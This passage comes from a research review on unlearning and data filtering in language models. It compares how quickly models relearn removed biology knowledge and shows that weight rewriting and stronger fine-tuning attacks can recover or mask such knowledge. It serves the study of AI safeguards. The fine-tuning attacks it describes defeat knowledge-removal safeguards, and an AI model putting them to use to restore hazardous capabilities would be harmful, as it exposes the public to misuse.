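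They used this method on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They then measured how much fine-tuning the model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model:

| Treatment | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
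| Removable parameters | 350 | 92 million |

The model with removable parameters relearned biology as slowly as the most heavily filtered model, while keeping more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. It was also slightly worse on general text, which may partly explain why it relearned slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models at the same level of general ability, it eventually relearned at the same pace as the model filtered only for biology.

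The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million of the Spanish tokens unlabelled. The weights not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish from these tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the reserved weights had specialized in Spanish, they absorbed most of the learning from unlabelled Spanish text. The share that leaked into other weights shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

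These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether they could carry out a dangerous task. The method also slowed training by about 5 to 6%. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied a related technique to reinforcement learning in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it targets unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge.

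### Why relearning speed can mislead

All these comparisons assume that a model relearns slowly because it lacks knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that speed also depends on how the weights happen to encode the model's function. Suppose a model's output is

a · b · x

and the correct answer is x, which is either 1 or −1. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always zero, so the model knows nothing about the task. A single step of gradient descent can nevertheless change a to 1 and solve it. If a and b are both 0, the output is also always zero, but the gradient is zero too and the model never learns. The two models are equally ignorant and behave identically, yet one relearns at once and the other never does.

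Rosati and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote some of the weights in a way that left each model's output unchanged but altered how quickly it learned. They then fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9% | 60.0% |
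| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn quickly | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that the apparent benefit of filtering in these models is an artefact of how the weights are written. The data don't support such a strong claim, because the table compares a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model that nobody has tried to speed up. A fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. Even without a speed-up, the unfiltered model was 6 points ahead on the held-out questions, which are the better measure of retained knowledge. That gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. The experiment was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 steps. It does show that the size of the benefit depends on the attack, and that an attacker may be able to reduce it with little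 effort.

Their experiment with a small BERT model shows more directly how relearning tests can mislead. Models that had learned a task and then unlearned it took an average of 252 steps to relearn it, while models that had never trained on the task took 75. That gives an Anamnesis Index of 3.4, well above the value of 1 that indicates removal. For one of the unlearned models, rewriting the weights cut the relearning time from 280 steps to 25, which would have lowered its index from 3.7 to 0.33. The rewriting didn't change the knowledge in the model, so the slow relearning must have come largely from weights that were hard to train. The lower index doesn't prove that the model retained the task, because the researchers didn't speed up the never-trained models in the same way.

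Fast recovery can also wrongly suggest that a model still had the knowledge. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers retrained without one of their ten classes. An existing relearning method raised their accuracy on the missing class to between 20% and 89%. Features learned from the other classes had evidently made the missing one easy to learn.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that accuracy gains during relearning are hard to compare between models that began with different amounts of apparent forgetting, so it matched models by their accuracy after unlearning before using Deeb and Roger's test. Even with this matching, its own method led to lower accuracy on the untaught facts, although retraining still recovered some of them.

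Results also depend on how strong an attack the tester uses. *DETER* (2026), which studies how to suppress knowledge during pretraining, cites evidence that stronger fine-tuning can greatly reduce the durability that earlier studies reported. It therefore tunes the learning rate of its attacks rather than fixing it. A good relearning test should tune the learning rate separately for the treated model and the reference, since the setting that works best on one may work badly on the other.

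A careful search that finds no hidden knowledge doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because a better search may find it later. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. After trying an unusually wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.
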